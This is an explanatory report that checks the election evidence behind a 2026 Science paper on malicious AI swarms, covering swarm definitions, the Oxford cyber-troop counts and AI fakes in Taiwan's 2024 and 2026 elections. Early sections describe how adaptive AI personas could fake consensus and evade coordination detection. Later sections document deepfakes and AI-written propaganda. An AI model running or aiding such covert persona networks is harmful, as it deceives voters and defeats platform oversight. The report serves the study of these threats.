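# The election evidence behind the 2026 Science paper on malicious AI swarms

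## What does the paper say about elections, and on what sources?

On 22 January 2026, 22 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that coordinated groups of AI-run online personas, which they called malicious AI swarms, could manipulate public opinion in democracies. Most of their article is about what swarms might do in future, but one short passage is about past elections. There they wrote that "AI-supported election interference is no longer hypothetical" and pointed to the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Press coverage of the article later added Brazil and Ireland, along with a count of 70 countries. Some of these claims are much better supported than others, and a few do not appear in the article's main text.

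*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Science*'s Policy Forum, a section for articles that draw policy lessons from existing research. It therefore contains no new experiment, survey or dataset, and its factual claims are only as reliable as the works it cites. It lists fifteen references, and a separate supplementary file contains the full bibliography. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, and Jonas Kunst, of BI Norwegian Business School, contributed equally. Their twenty co-authors include computer scientists, psychologists who study misinformation, Audrey Tang of Taiwan's foreign ministry and Maria Ressa, a co-founder of the Philippine news organisation Rappler.

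An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape what a public believes or talks about. Governments ran such operations long before social media. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, the preprint of the *Science* article, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) mention covert US efforts against Latin American leaders and the Soviet claim that AIDS was an American bioweapon. Online, these operations often take the form of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts hide who runs them and act together to mislead others. For years this was slow work because staff wrote posts by hand or used simple automated accounts (bots) to repeat one message until a platform's ranking system picked it up. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can write as many different posts as an operator wants, at very little cost.

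### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that meets five conditions. AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and act over many steps. In a swarm, they keep lasting identities and a memory of earlier exchanges. They coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's responses. They work with "minimal human oversight", and they can operate on more than one platform.

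According to the paper, one operator could run thousands of AI personas, which are fake online people whose posts, pictures or replies come from AI. The personas would adapt to their surroundings and occasionally synchronise with a central node that keeps them working towards the same goal. Software would map who is connected to whom, pick out communities that look receptive and fit each message to a community's beliefs and slang. The swarm would then try many variants of a message, measure how people respond and spread the most successful ones. Because software needs no rest, the personas could stay in a community for as long as the operator wished.

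Platforms and researchers usually find coordinated accounts by looking for activity too similar to be independent, such as identical text or matching posting times. Personas with different faces, vocabularies and daily rhythms show much less of this similarity. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst describe a swarm as "less like a megaphone and more like a coordinated social organism" in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay that accompanied the article.

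The operator wants to create synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. In UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026), Schroeder emphasizes this over plain falsehood: "The danger isn't only false content". People adjust their opinions to what they think their peers believe, so a faked majority could move opinion even if no post were untrue, and a fact-checker would have little to correct.

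The definition is demanding, and an outsider can check only part of it. Account histories show whether identities last. Statistics on timing and wording can point to coordination, but the definition describes agents that vary their output, which weakens that test. It is harder to show that accounts changed their behavior because of feedback. It is almost impossible to tell from outside how much human oversight there was. An investigator would need leaked files, seized servers or logs from the company whose model the operator used.

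*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, starts from the *Science* article and proposes a definition of a swarm that is meant to be tested empirically. The definition requires multiple agents, persistent roles or identities, coordination, adaptation and the allocation of tasks among the agents. It does not require low human oversight or operation across platforms. The paper also distinguishes adaptive campaigns by many agents from people using AI to produce content and from sets of coordinated synthetic personas. This distinction is useful for elections because AI-written posts, or even a few hundred fake people with AI-made faces, are not enough to show that a swarm was involved.

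The May 2025 preprint had no five-part definition, and in it Schroeder and colleagues expected human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term, with the agents doing only limited adaptation. The definition that *Science* printed eight months later includes a condition about oversight, so a network that people steer closely would not count as a swarm, however many AI personas it contained. Anyone who claims to have found a swarm in an election has to say whether they mean the preprint's idea of a swarm or the published definition.

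The passage on 2024 concerns something simpler than AI swarms. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, through ordinary editing or false captions. Cheapfakes can fool just as many people, and a count of election fakes that includes both overstates what AI contributed. A fabricated news outlet is a website that poses as a news organisation to spread planted stories, which may or may not be written with AI.

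*Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues that security researchers should also distinguish deepfakes from promotional uses of AI and from uses that are obvious to the viewer. For example, a party that posts an AI-made cartoon of its own candidate is using AI in an election but hardly interfering in it. The study found that AI helped propagandists communicate across languages and media and evade detection, much of which a count of deepfakes would miss.

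### Five questions for each case

"Interference" can mean anything from one fake clip to a changed result. Five questions, here called the levels of evidence, help to tell such cases apart:

1. Presence: did the clip, account or website exist, and did someone use AI to make it?
2. Reach: how many people saw it? View counts are a rough guide, since one person can account for several views and bots can add more.
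3. Attribution: who ran it, and how confident are the investigators? A court record is worth more than a guess from the content's political slant.
4. Coordination: did several accounts or outlets act together under one direction, and did people or AI agents do the coordinating?
5. Effect: did it change anybody's opinion or vote? To answer this a researcher needs some comparison with similar people who did not see the material.

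Answering one question about an operation does not answer the others. Millions of people may watch a deepfake that nobody can trace, and investigators may firmly attribute an operation that reached almost no one. The claims in the *Science* article also need different amounts of proof. A few deceptive AI fakes aimed at voters are enough to show that interference is "no longer hypothetical", but the larger warning about swarms depends on coordination and effect.

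### How the election passage changed

The passage on elections has had at least two wordings, one in the May and June 2025 versions of the preprint and another in the published article. Both begin by stating that AI-supported election interference is no longer hypothetical, and both introduce that statement with "Consequently". The lines just before it describe what language models can do: they write persuasive text at scale, they have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, and open releases make them easy to obtain. None of this shows that anybody interfered in an election, so the evidence has to come from the sentence after the statement, which the authors rewrote for the published article.

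In the preprint, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan and India "saw AI-generated deepfakes" and that "entire fabricated news outlets" were now steering debates on subjects from climate policy to foreign aid. They followed these claims with one reference, a paper by Tetiana Schipper on combating misinformation in the Philippines' 2025 election. Judging by its title, that paper is an odd source for deepfakes in Taiwan and India, but it may mention them in passing, or they may have cited it only for the fabricated outlets.

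The preprint's bibliography already included a more fitting source, a study by Hung and colleagues at National Taiwan University of AI disinformation attacks during Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. The preprint cites it several paragraphs earlier for a different point, that generative tools increase the output of propaganda without making it less credible. Judging by their titles, none of the bibliography's 58 entries is a comparable source on India.

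In the published sentence, which is shorter, Schroeder and colleagues added Indonesia and the United States, so that four campaigns "saw deepfakes". They cut the examples of climate policy and foreign aid, and wrote that fabricated outlets "influence" debates rather than "steer" them. They also dropped the reference to the Philippine paper without replacing it. The Taiwan study is missing from the printed list too, and none of the fifteen remaining works is a study of deepfakes in any of the four campaigns. The closest is a study by Wack and colleagues of AI in a state-backed disinformation campaign, which Schroeder and colleagues cite for AI's effect on the volume and credibility of propaganda.

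The claim may still be correct without a reference. The article is only four pages long, and the fuller bibliography is in the supplementary materials. Tang, who has served as Taiwan's digital minister, and Ressa, who runs a newsroom, also have practical experience in this field. But readers can't tell from the article which deepfakes the sentence refers to. It would be true whether they were crude fakes that fact-checkers caught within hours or convincing ones that spread for weeks, and whether they came from a foreign state, a rival party or a teenager.

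The claim is also narrow. The authors link only the deepfakes to the four campaigns. They mention the fabricated outlets in a separate clause, without naming a country, date or election. By using the verb "influence", they assert some effect on debates, but they offer no measure of it. They give no audience figures, name no perpetrator and do not claim that any vote changed. Under the five questions, this is a claim about presence.

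Retellings soon combined the paper's claims about deepfakes and fabricated outlets. In *Malicious AI Swarms Could Hijack Democracy and May Even Go Unnoticed*, Newton reports remarks by Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of the paper's co-authors, that link both to the United States, Taiwan, Indonesia and India. Newton adds that full-scale swarms are still theoretical.

The rest of the article is similarly cautious, and mostly describes what swarms could do to elections. They could target particular groups of voters to keep them at home or bring them out. They could also spread doubt about electoral commissions and courts until postponing an election or rejecting a certified result began to seem acceptable. Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways "conditional claims that may materialize". They also note that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 Twitter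 operation. They insist that a threat "is not theoretical" in only one other place, when discussing the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites apparently built to feed false stories to AI models.

Early publicity also placed the threat in the future. The Max Planck Society's press release, *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, is about "the next generation of influence operations". In the Guardian article *Experts warn of threat to democracy from 'AI bot swarms'*, Booth, Schroeder and Kunst named the 2028 US presidential election as the one the technology could disrupt.

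City St George's, University of London, hosts a free copy of the article, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*. It is labeled the accepted version on its cover sheet, but the text is the preprint's, which lists two countries instead of four and still cites the Philippine paper. Anyone who quotes that passage from this copy will attribute to the 2026 article a sentence that *Science* did not print.

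### Brazil, Ireland and the 70 countries

The published article mentions Brazil once, in a paragraph of history before the discussion of generative AI. Schroeder and colleagues list Brazil with Brexit, the United States and the Philippines as a target of online manipulation by domestic politicians and foreign states. The preprint has a similar list and includes among its sources Dan Arnaudo's 2017 study of social bots in Brazilian elections, which is several years older than the AI tools at issue. Neither text mentions Ireland.

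The examples of Brazil and Ireland come from a later news story, Wilkins's *Experts Warn of AI Swarms Hijacking Democracy With Fake Citizens*, published on the technology site Futurism in April 2026. Wilkins wrote that incidents of AI-driven misinformation in Brazilian and Irish elections show that democratic institutions are already under attack, but did not put this claim in quotation marks or describe any incident. In the preceding sentence, Wilkins attributed to the researchers the quotation "organized social media manipulation has expanded from 28 countries in 2017 to 70 countries". The word "today", which follows the quotation, is Wilkins's own.

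The numbers match those in *2019 Global Inventory of Organised Social Media Manipulation* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2019), which gives a count of 70 for 2019. The preprint cites the inventory as background on earlier online manipulation, but it is not among the fifteen references in *Science*. The count predates the 2024 elections by five years and covers manipulation by governments and parties whether or not they used AI.

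The source of Wilkins's quotation is unconfirmed. The quoted words are in neither the article's main text nor the preprint, so they most likely come from the supplementary materials. The rest of the Futurism story gives this guess some support. Its other long quotation, about systems that coordinate autonomously and fabricate consensus, ends with "efficiently", as in *Science*, where the preprint has "at minimal cost", so Wilkins was working from the published article or from something that came with it. The story also mentions the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, which is in the preprint but not in the printed article. Perhaps the authors moved their longer history of online manipulation, with the Oxford figures, into the supplement when they shortened the text. But the mention of Myanmar is weak evidence for this, because plenty of journalists know about Facebook's part there without reading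 a supplement.

There is even less evidence that the researchers gave Brazil and Ireland as examples. The supplement may name them, or they may come from another source that Wilkins did not identify. Neither country should be listed among the researchers' examples until someone can point to the passage that names it.

Aggregator sites that condensed the Futurism story then wrote that AI swarms "now affect 70 countries", which Wilkins had not written. The figure of 70 refers to countries with organised manipulation on social media. Neither the *Science* article nor the Oxford inventory contains a count of countries with AI swarms.

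| Claim | Where it appears | Source given there |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns of Taiwan and India | Preprint by Schroeder and colleagues; *Science* article by Schroeder and colleagues | Preprint: a paper on the Philippines' 2025 election. *Science*: no reference at the sentence |
| Deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns of Indonesia and the United States | *Science* article only | No reference at the sentence |
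| Fabricated news outlets affect public debates | Preprint and *Science* article | Preprint: the same Philippine paper. *Science*: no reference at the sentence |
| Brazil as a target of earlier online manipulation | Preprint and *Science* article | Preprint: a group of six works, one of them on Brazilian bots. *Science*: no reference at the sentence |
| AI-driven misinformation in Brazilian and Irish elections | Wilkins | None; origin unconfirmed |
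| Organised manipulation rose from 28 countries to 70 | Wilkins, as a quotation from the researchers | Origin of the quotation unconfirmed; the numbers match Bradshaw and Howard |
| AI swarms "now affect 70 countries" | Aggregator sites | The Futurism story, which does not contain the claim |

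## What does the rise from 28 to 70 countries count?

The numbers come from the Oxford Internet Institute, where Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard kept an inventory of "cyber troops", their name for government or party teams that manipulate public opinion on social media. They found evidence of such teams in 28 countries in 2017, 48 in 2018, 70 in 2019 and 81 in 2020. The count reached 70 three years before the release of ChatGPT, when generative AI was not yet in wide use.

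The inventory lists a country because of what its own government or parties did, so a country that was only a target of foreign operations would not qualify. It does not count AI swarms. Taiwan, India, the United States and Brazil have been on the list since 2017, and Indonesia joined in 2019. Ireland, which Wilkins mentioned alongside the figure of 70, is in none of the four editions.

### How a country got onto the list

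Bradshaw and Howard (2017) built the first inventory, *Troops, Trolls and Troublemakers*, mostly from news reports. They searched the news archive LexisNexis and three search engines for combinations of words such as "troll", "psyops" and "sock puppet" (a fake persona). They graded each article's credibility on a three-point scale and discarded the lowest grade, which covered content farms and hyper-partisan blogs. They used the rest to record each team's size, budget, methods and place in government. The first search produced 104 articles, and they identified 23 countries from the 83 they kept.

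They then read reports from think tanks, universities, governments and civil society groups, which added two countries. The remaining three probably came from further research on countries with known trolling or bots. One passage of the 2017 paper still gives the total as 25.

Finally, they asked country experts to check the facts and suggest sources in other languages. They used information from an expert only if they could confirm it in a published source, so the first count is based entirely on public documents. In *Challenging Truth and Trust*, Bradshaw and Howard (2018) added a step before the expert check, in which research assistants wrote a profile of each country. Experts reviewed the material for 34 of the 48 countries that year.

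In *The Global Disinformation Order*, Bradshaw and Howard (2019) counted a country if at least one party or government agency used social media to shape attitudes at home. They required signs of formal organisation, so they excluded enthusiasts who merely shared a government's goals. But "shaping attitudes" is a broad criterion, as MIT Technology Review's *70 countries around the world now run organized disinformation campaigns* pointed out at the time. Bradshaw and Howard included politicians who had amassed fake followers, such as Mitt Romney in the United States and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, alongside disinformation campaigns on WhatsApp in Brazil, India and Nigeria.

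Each country counts once, whatever the size of its operation. The 2019 inventory lists twelve countries as "high" capacity, among them China, where estimates of the workforce ran from 300,000 to two million people. It lists another twelve as "minimal", a category that includes countries where one or two politicians had experimented with the tools. Of the five levels of evidence, the inventory covers presence and attribution, with some evidence of coordination. It does not measure how many people saw the material or whether it changed any votes.

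| Inventory | Countries with cyber troops | Countries where private firms took part | Languages the team read itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 28 | 9 | 1 |
| 2018 | 48 | 21 | 8 |
| 2019 | 70 | 25 | 12 |
| 2020 | 81 | 48 | 8 |

### Operations abroad and hired firms

Bradshaw and Howard separately counted states that ran operations in other countries. Their 2019 count lists seven: China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. The names came from Facebook and Twitter, which had recently begun to publish some information about the foreign operations they removed. The count therefore depends on what two American companies chose to investigate and disclose, and Bradshaw and Howard warned that it did not capture the full extent of foreign activity. The United States is not among the seven, although the same edition mentions a fake social network that USAID, the US foreign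 aid agency, created in Cuba.

In January 2021 the fourth inventory, *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021), reported that private firms were running manipulation campaigns for political clients in 48 countries, up from 25 a year earlier. This count is separate from the 48 countries in the 2018 inventory. One firm, the Archimedes Group of Israel, ran campaigns in Africa, Latin America and South East Asia. Bradshaw and colleagues found contracts worth almost $60 million since 2009 and suspected that the true total was much higher. Hiring a firm also makes attribution harder, because an investigator who identifies the firm still has to find out who paid it.

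### Real growth or better detection?

Bradshaw and Howard wrote that only part of the rise to 70 countries came from new entrants, which were trying out these methods during elections or to control information. They also wrote that journalists, academics and activists now had better digital tools and a more precise vocabulary for spotting organised manipulation. Their own search terms had improved since 2017, when the keywords did not include "disinformation" or "misinformation". With the better terms, they found that many countries had shown elements of organised manipulation for the past decade.

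Every country listed in one inventory also appears in all the later ones. In 2019 Bradshaw and Howard marked the teams in Ecuador, South Korea and Taiwan "No Longer Active" but still counted all three countries. The total is therefore closer to the number of countries where anyone had ever documented cyber troops than to the number where they were active that year. The Oxford Internet Institute's press round-up, *Coverage* (2019), includes a New York Times headline in the correct tense, "At least 70 countries have had disinformation campaigns". MIT Technology Review's headline instead described the same countries as running campaigns "now".

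A list like this can grow even if the number of manipulating states stays the same. Suppose the same 100 states manipulate opinion every year, and a state stays on the list once researchers have found it. If researchers find a share *p* of the unlisted states each year, a list of *L* states grows by *p* × (100 − *L*) that year.

| Year | States that manipulate | Not yet listed | Chance of being found that year | Newly listed | Total listed |
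|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 28% | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 100 | 72 | 28% | 20 | 48 |
| 3 | 100 | 52 | 42% | 22 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 37% | 11 | 81 |

In the second year the total goes from 28 to 48 because researchers have another year to look, not because they are better at finding states. In the third year better tools raise the chance of detection, and the list grows faster than it otherwise would. Over the four years, a state's chance of having been found at some point climbs from 28% to 81%, while the number of manipulating states stays the same. The percentages were chosen to match the Oxford series, so the match is no evidence that the real number stayed the same. It only shows that the totals are not enough to determine whether the real number changed.

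Dates are more useful because they can show whether a state started late or researchers noticed it late. The 2018 inventory gives the year of the first report for each country. Of the 20 countries that were new that year, 13 have a first report from 2016 or earlier, before the first inventory came out. Counted by these dates, the total rose from 40 countries at the end of 2016 to 48, rather than from 28 to 48.

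The second edition also gave earlier dates for some of the original 28 countries. The earliest report moved from 2011 to 2008 for the United States, from 2013 to 2008 for Israel, from 2017 to 2014 for Mexico, and back by one year for both Serbia and Ukraine. No country's date became later. This is what one would expect if the researchers were finding older cases they had missed.

Austria's first report is dated 2005, a year before Twitter launched, so the researchers must have defined a first report loosely. Delayed detection also affects the most recent years, so 48 was probably too low as well, and the true rise between 2017 and 2018 could have been larger or smaller than eight.

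The 2019 inventory doesn't give dates, but its capacity grades are weaker evidence of when the teams were formed. Half of the 22 countries added that year, including Malta, Sudan and Uzbekistan, were graded "medium" capacity, which means their teams have full-time staff who work all year round. A government can set up such a team within a year, but it seems unlikely that all eleven did so between one edition and the next.

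### Languages, press freedom and changing definitions

In 2017 the researchers read only English-language news and reports, though they also consulted experts. For the 2019 edition they could read twelve languages, and BBC Monitoring, which follows and translates foreign media, helped with eleven more countries. Seven of those eleven were new to the list that year: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, North Macedonia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Greece also joined the list in the year the team added Greek. In 2020 BBC Monitoring helped with six of the eleven new countries.

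This evidence for better detection may be weaker than it looks, because the team may have asked for translations only after it already suspected these countries. Translation also did not guarantee a place on the list. BBC Monitoring supplied material on Turkmenistan in 2019, but Turkmenistan is in none of the inventories. Language coverage sometimes got worse, too. By 2020 the team no longer read Portuguese and relied on English reporting for Brazil. Because the list never drops a country, losing a language could only slow its growth.

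The method begins with what journalists publish, so press freedom affects which countries are counted. Dutch reporters could write about a politician's fake followers, and that evidence went into the inventory. In Turkmenistan, where independent journalism barely exists, a much larger operation might leave no public trace. A country's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened there. This bias can also affect the trend, because once Facebook and Twitter began to announce which accounts they had removed, researchers had a source on closed countries that did not depend on local reporters.

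The definition narrowed in 2018. In 2017 it included military teams and campaigns aimed at foreign publics, and some of the activity was open or fairly harmless. The British Army's 77th Brigade had a small presence on Facebook and Twitter under its own name, and the Czech entry was a government centre of about 20 people that posted fact-checks. From 2018 Bradshaw and Howard described each listed country as having at least one party or agency that tried to shape public opinion at home. This change might have removed a country or two, but every country from the 2017 list stayed on it.

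The definition widened again in 2020, when Bradshaw and colleagues began to count state-funded media as government agencies if states used them to spread propaganda. Their example was Belarus, which was new to the list that year. In the same edition, the number of countries with government involvement rose from 44 to 62. The inventory does not show how much of that increase came from the new rule.

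There is also evidence that the practice really spread. In the 2019 edition, Bradshaw and Howard cite reports that Russian operatives trained military officers in Myanmar and that an Ethiopian agency sent staff to China for training. China had mostly kept to domestic platforms until that year, when it began to use Facebook, Twitter and YouTube against the protesters in Hong Kong. For seven of the 20 countries added in 2018, the first reports date from 2017 or 2018, so these countries may have been new to the practice. The most likely reading is that more governments and parties took up these methods between 2017 and 2019, but far fewer than the 150% increase printed in the 2019 inventory suggests, though how many fewer can only be guessed.

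### After 2020

The fourth inventory seems to have been the last, so a writer who wanted the latest figure in 2026 should have cited 81 countries and dated the figure to 2020. The series has no figure for the period when chatbots and image generators came into wide use.

It does give a fairly good picture of what came just before. Bradshaw and colleagues found accounts run by people in 79 of the 81 countries and automated accounts in 57. They looked for deepfakes but found few used for political deception. AI appeared more often in the profile pictures of fake accounts. Cheapfakes were still much more important than deepfakes. Before Argentina's 2019 election, for instance, somebody altered a video of the security minister, Patricia Bullrich, to make her look drunk.

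Even an up-to-date inventory of cyber troops would not show how many countries have AI swarms, because cyber troops are defined by whom they work for, while Schroeder and colleagues define swarms by how the agents behave. A party that pays students to post comments has cyber troops but no swarm. A criminal group with a few thousand adaptive AI personas could have a swarm, but it would not be included in the Oxford count unless it worked with a government or party.

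The same difficulty affects comparisons with newer statistics. Counts of AI incidents in elections usually count single clips or campaigns, and they can include a country because of something a foreign state or a lone prankster did. A new count that extended the Oxford series would have to count countries whose own governments or parties manipulate opinion, and keep the old cases on the list. To find out whether the practice is growing, researchers would do better to drop the old cases and require evidence of activity in each year. They would also have to search the same languages and apply the same definition every time.

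## What was done in Taiwan's elections?

On 13 January 2024 Taiwan's voters elected Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) as president. Lai won about 40% of the vote against Hou Yu-ih of the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with China, and Ko Wen-je of the smaller Taiwan People's Party. The DPP lost its legislative majority the same day. China had an obvious interest in the result because it claims Taiwan as its territory, calls the DPP separatist and refuses to deal with the party.

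Researchers and technology companies found AI-made fakes in that campaign, so the *Science* article is right about Taiwan, but the best-documented fakes reached few people. Audiences were much larger before the local elections of 28 November 2026. One set of fake videos got tens of millions of views, and researchers also reported accounts with AI-made identities. In most of these operations, AI supplied pictures, voices or text, while people seem to have run the accounts.

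### AI material in the 2024 campaign

One campaign attacked Tsai Ing-wen, the outgoing president, who could not stand again. In early January 2024 a network of fake accounts began promoting *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, an e-book of more than 300 pages with false allegations about corruption and her private life. 李 summarises research on the network by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, in *澳洲智庫ASPI報告揭露 台灣2024總統大選期間的中國假訊息網絡*. The operators uploaded the book to a free data repository, then spread links through private messages and reposts on WeChat, TikTok, Reddit, Facebook and X. They had earlier spread false stories about Covid-19 the same way.

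The network also published videos in which computer-generated news anchors promoted material from the book. Microsoft's threat analysts reported in April 2024 that the network had made such anchors with CapCut, a consumer video editor from TikTok's owner ByteDance, so the work needed no special skill. Jao (2026) reports in *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* that the campaign had "practically no engagement from organic users", meaning real people who came across it by themselves. Listing the e-book and the anchors as two AI incidents would count one campaign twice. The evidence of AI use also concerns the videos, not the book, which people could have written.

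ASPI attributed the campaign to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network of fake accounts that Google calls Dragonbridge. Google also documented the campaign, and its agreement matters because it can see account records that outsiders can't. ASPI had noticed earlier that the accounts mostly posted between 9 am and 9 pm Beijing time. Those hours suggest paid staff, but Taipei is in the same time zone as Beijing, so they don't show which side of the strait the staff were on. US Justice Department documents are better evidence of a link to the Chinese state. According to 李, they connect the network, with some uncertainty, to Chinese law enforcement, the foreign ministry or the Communist Party's United Front Work Department.

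The fake audio of Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, appeared on election day. Gou had left the presidential race in November 2023. The clips, posted on YouTube, used a voice like his to endorse one of the remaining candidates. Microsoft attributed them to Spamouflage, which it calls Storm-1376, and judged that the voice was probably AI-generated because Gou had made no such statement. YouTube acted before the clips reached many people. A forged letter with the same endorsement had circulated a few days earlier, and fact-checkers had already exposed it.

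Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state-linked group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. The recording is therefore an important precedent, although the finding that AI made it is only probable. The DPP was also careful when it included the clip in a 2026 warning about AI, and Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026) describes it as a "suspected fake recording". On the five questions, AI was probably present in the Gou audio, a perpetrator has been named, and the audio had very little reach.

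Radio Free Asia reports that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence operations, found that operators also used generative AI for large-scale spam during the 2024 election. The preprint by Schroeder and colleagues cites the study by Hung and others for much the same point. Posting more does not necessarily bring a larger audience, as the *Secret History* campaign showed.

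### Rumours, cheapfakes and fact-checking

Much of Spamouflage's activity in 2024 had no obvious need for AI. On X, Facebook, personal blogs and the writing platform Medium, its accounts accused Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim, of taking military funds and secretly agreeing to buy American arms worth 2 trillion Taiwan dollars. They also spread doctored pictures to suggest that the foreign minister, Joseph Wu, was having an affair. A person with ordinary editing software could have made these pictures, and without evidence of AI they should be classed as cheapfakes.

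One of the most damaging clips of election night was also a cheapfake. It showed a poll worker recording a vote for the wrong candidate, and people shared it as proof of fraud. The Associated Press soon reported that somebody had cut the video selectively. Voters had noticed the mistake, and the staff had corrected it. Because the clip showed a real mistake, a deepfake detector would not have flagged it.

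Not every false claim came from an influence operation. In *2024 年臺灣與美國總統大選的不實訊息觀察* (邱, 李 and colleagues, 2025), staff of the Taiwan FactCheck Center describe a mixture of deliberate and accidental falsehoods, which grows as people care more about a subject. Somebody who misreads a clip of a vote count and forwards it to relatives can do as much to spread a rumour as a paid account.

Taiwan's defence depended heavily on groups outside government. The FactCheck Center, Doublethink Lab and the Taiwan Information Environment Research Center watched for new false stories, corrected them and taught people to recognise them. According to an article in the Taipei Times (2026), this network was fast, flexible and central to countering Chinese operations in 2024, but cuts in global funding have since weakened the field, and one regional group, the Asia Fact Check Lab, has closed.

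In May 2023 Taiwan's legislature gave candidates the right to ask the police for a forensic examination of a suspected deepfake. If the police confirm it, the candidate can demand its removal, and a platform that does not comply within two days faces a fine. Eddy Yen-Ting Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, found that nobody had reported an election deepfake through this procedure in three years. Lin blames safeguards for free speech that made the law too hard to use. As a result, there is no official list of confirmed fakes from 2024, and the record consists of cases that companies, fact-checkers and researchers chose to investigate.

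Lai might have won by more without the fakes, so his victory doesn't show that they failed. Low reach is better evidence of failure, since a recording can hardly change the vote of someone who never heard it or heard of it. This reasoning applies to the Gou audio and the *Secret History* videos, but hardly to the ordinary rumours, some of which spread much further. Fact-checkers responded quickly, but nobody can tell how many votes they protected without comparing people who saw their corrections with people who didn't.

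### GoLaxy, a stray prompt and a network run by hand

In August 2025 two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein, published an essay in the New York Times about GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company with ties to the government. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) explains that they drew on a large cache of documents that the university's Institute of National Security had uncovered. GoLaxy monitors social networks, identifies the people who shape opinion there and offers technology to influence the public.

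The cache runs to nearly 400 pages. In December the Taipei Times (2025), citing the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, reported that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" AI-driven propaganda campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and that its plans covered Taiwan's local elections in 2026 and presidential election in 2028. The word "apparently" is important because a company that sells to officials has reason to overstate how capable and widely used its products are. GoLaxy told the New York Times in 2025 that it had not built a bot network or worked on elections.

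A Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times in September 2025 that GoLaxy, which the official linked to the Chinese army, used generative AI to study personal data from 5,000 Taiwanese. In October 2026 security officials said that Beijing was using GoLaxy's system to produce fake personas in bulk and persuade voters individually, according to SETN's *習近平伸手介選／中共AI滲透網路社群 養生帳號暗藏反轉「洗腦」危機*. The officials may have intelligence that they can't publish, but Vanderbilt's own researchers looked for this kind of targeting a few weeks later and found no evidence of it.

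A much smaller finding gives stronger evidence that somebody used AI. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and at the research organisation RAND, led a team that examined a Chinese content farm, a site that publishes large numbers of cheap articles. In the editing history of one post, the team found a line from an AI prompt asking for a version in Traditional Chinese, the script that Taiwan uses, for a Taiwanese audience and in no more than 500 words. The line was online for less than two minutes.

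Hong Kong also uses Traditional Chinese, so the script alone would not have shown who the article was for. Jao therefore treats the mention of a Taiwanese audience as the important part. The prompt is strong evidence that AI rewrote one article for Taiwan. The quick correction suggests a person was checking the page, although it could have been software. The prompt does not show who paid for the article or how many people read it.

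In March 2026, Meta described an operation that showed no sign of AI. A network in China had targeted Taiwan through several Facebook pages that praised Beijing's positions and criticised the DPP. Its operators used proxy servers to make their accounts appear to be in Taiwan. They posed as ordinary advertisers and spent about $15,000 on ads, paid for in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. Jao concludes that they seem to have coordinated the accounts by hand. Because Meta had access to payment and login data, the evidence of where this operation came from is stronger than in most cases involving AI.

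### Fake videos before the 2026 local elections

Taiwan's elections on 28 November 2026 were for mayors and county chiefs, and the parties also saw them as a test for the 2028 presidential election. Puma Shen, a DPP politician who had criticised Beijing for years, ran for mayor of Taipei, an office that often leads to a presidential candidacy. Taiwan's National Security Bureau had reported 74% more instances of disinformation in 2025 than in 2023, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026). As with the Oxford inventories, better detection could explain some of the increase.

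Three days before the vote, 洪 (2026), in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*, summarised a joint investigation by the BBC's fact-checking team BBC Verify and the Taiwanese news organisation The Reporter. The two organisations found more than 500 fake videos about the DPP from a network linked to China. Most of the videos carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. The videos had received tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the four months before the election.

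The most widely shared deepfake put Shen's face on a man taking drugs. Shen denied being the man and took legal action. Other videos claimed that Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war, which the president's office called entirely untrue. Some revived a rumour that Tsai's doctorate from the London School of Economics was false, although the school had confirmed the degree in 2019. The network portrayed some KMT candidates favourably. One video depicted a made-up classroom fight between Shen and the KMT's Ko Chih-en.

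A viewer might believe the drug video, but probably not the clips that dressed Lai in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes. Those clips are closer to political cartoons, although publishing them through a covert foreign network is still interference. The total view count includes both kinds, so it overstates how many people saw something they could have mistaken for the truth.

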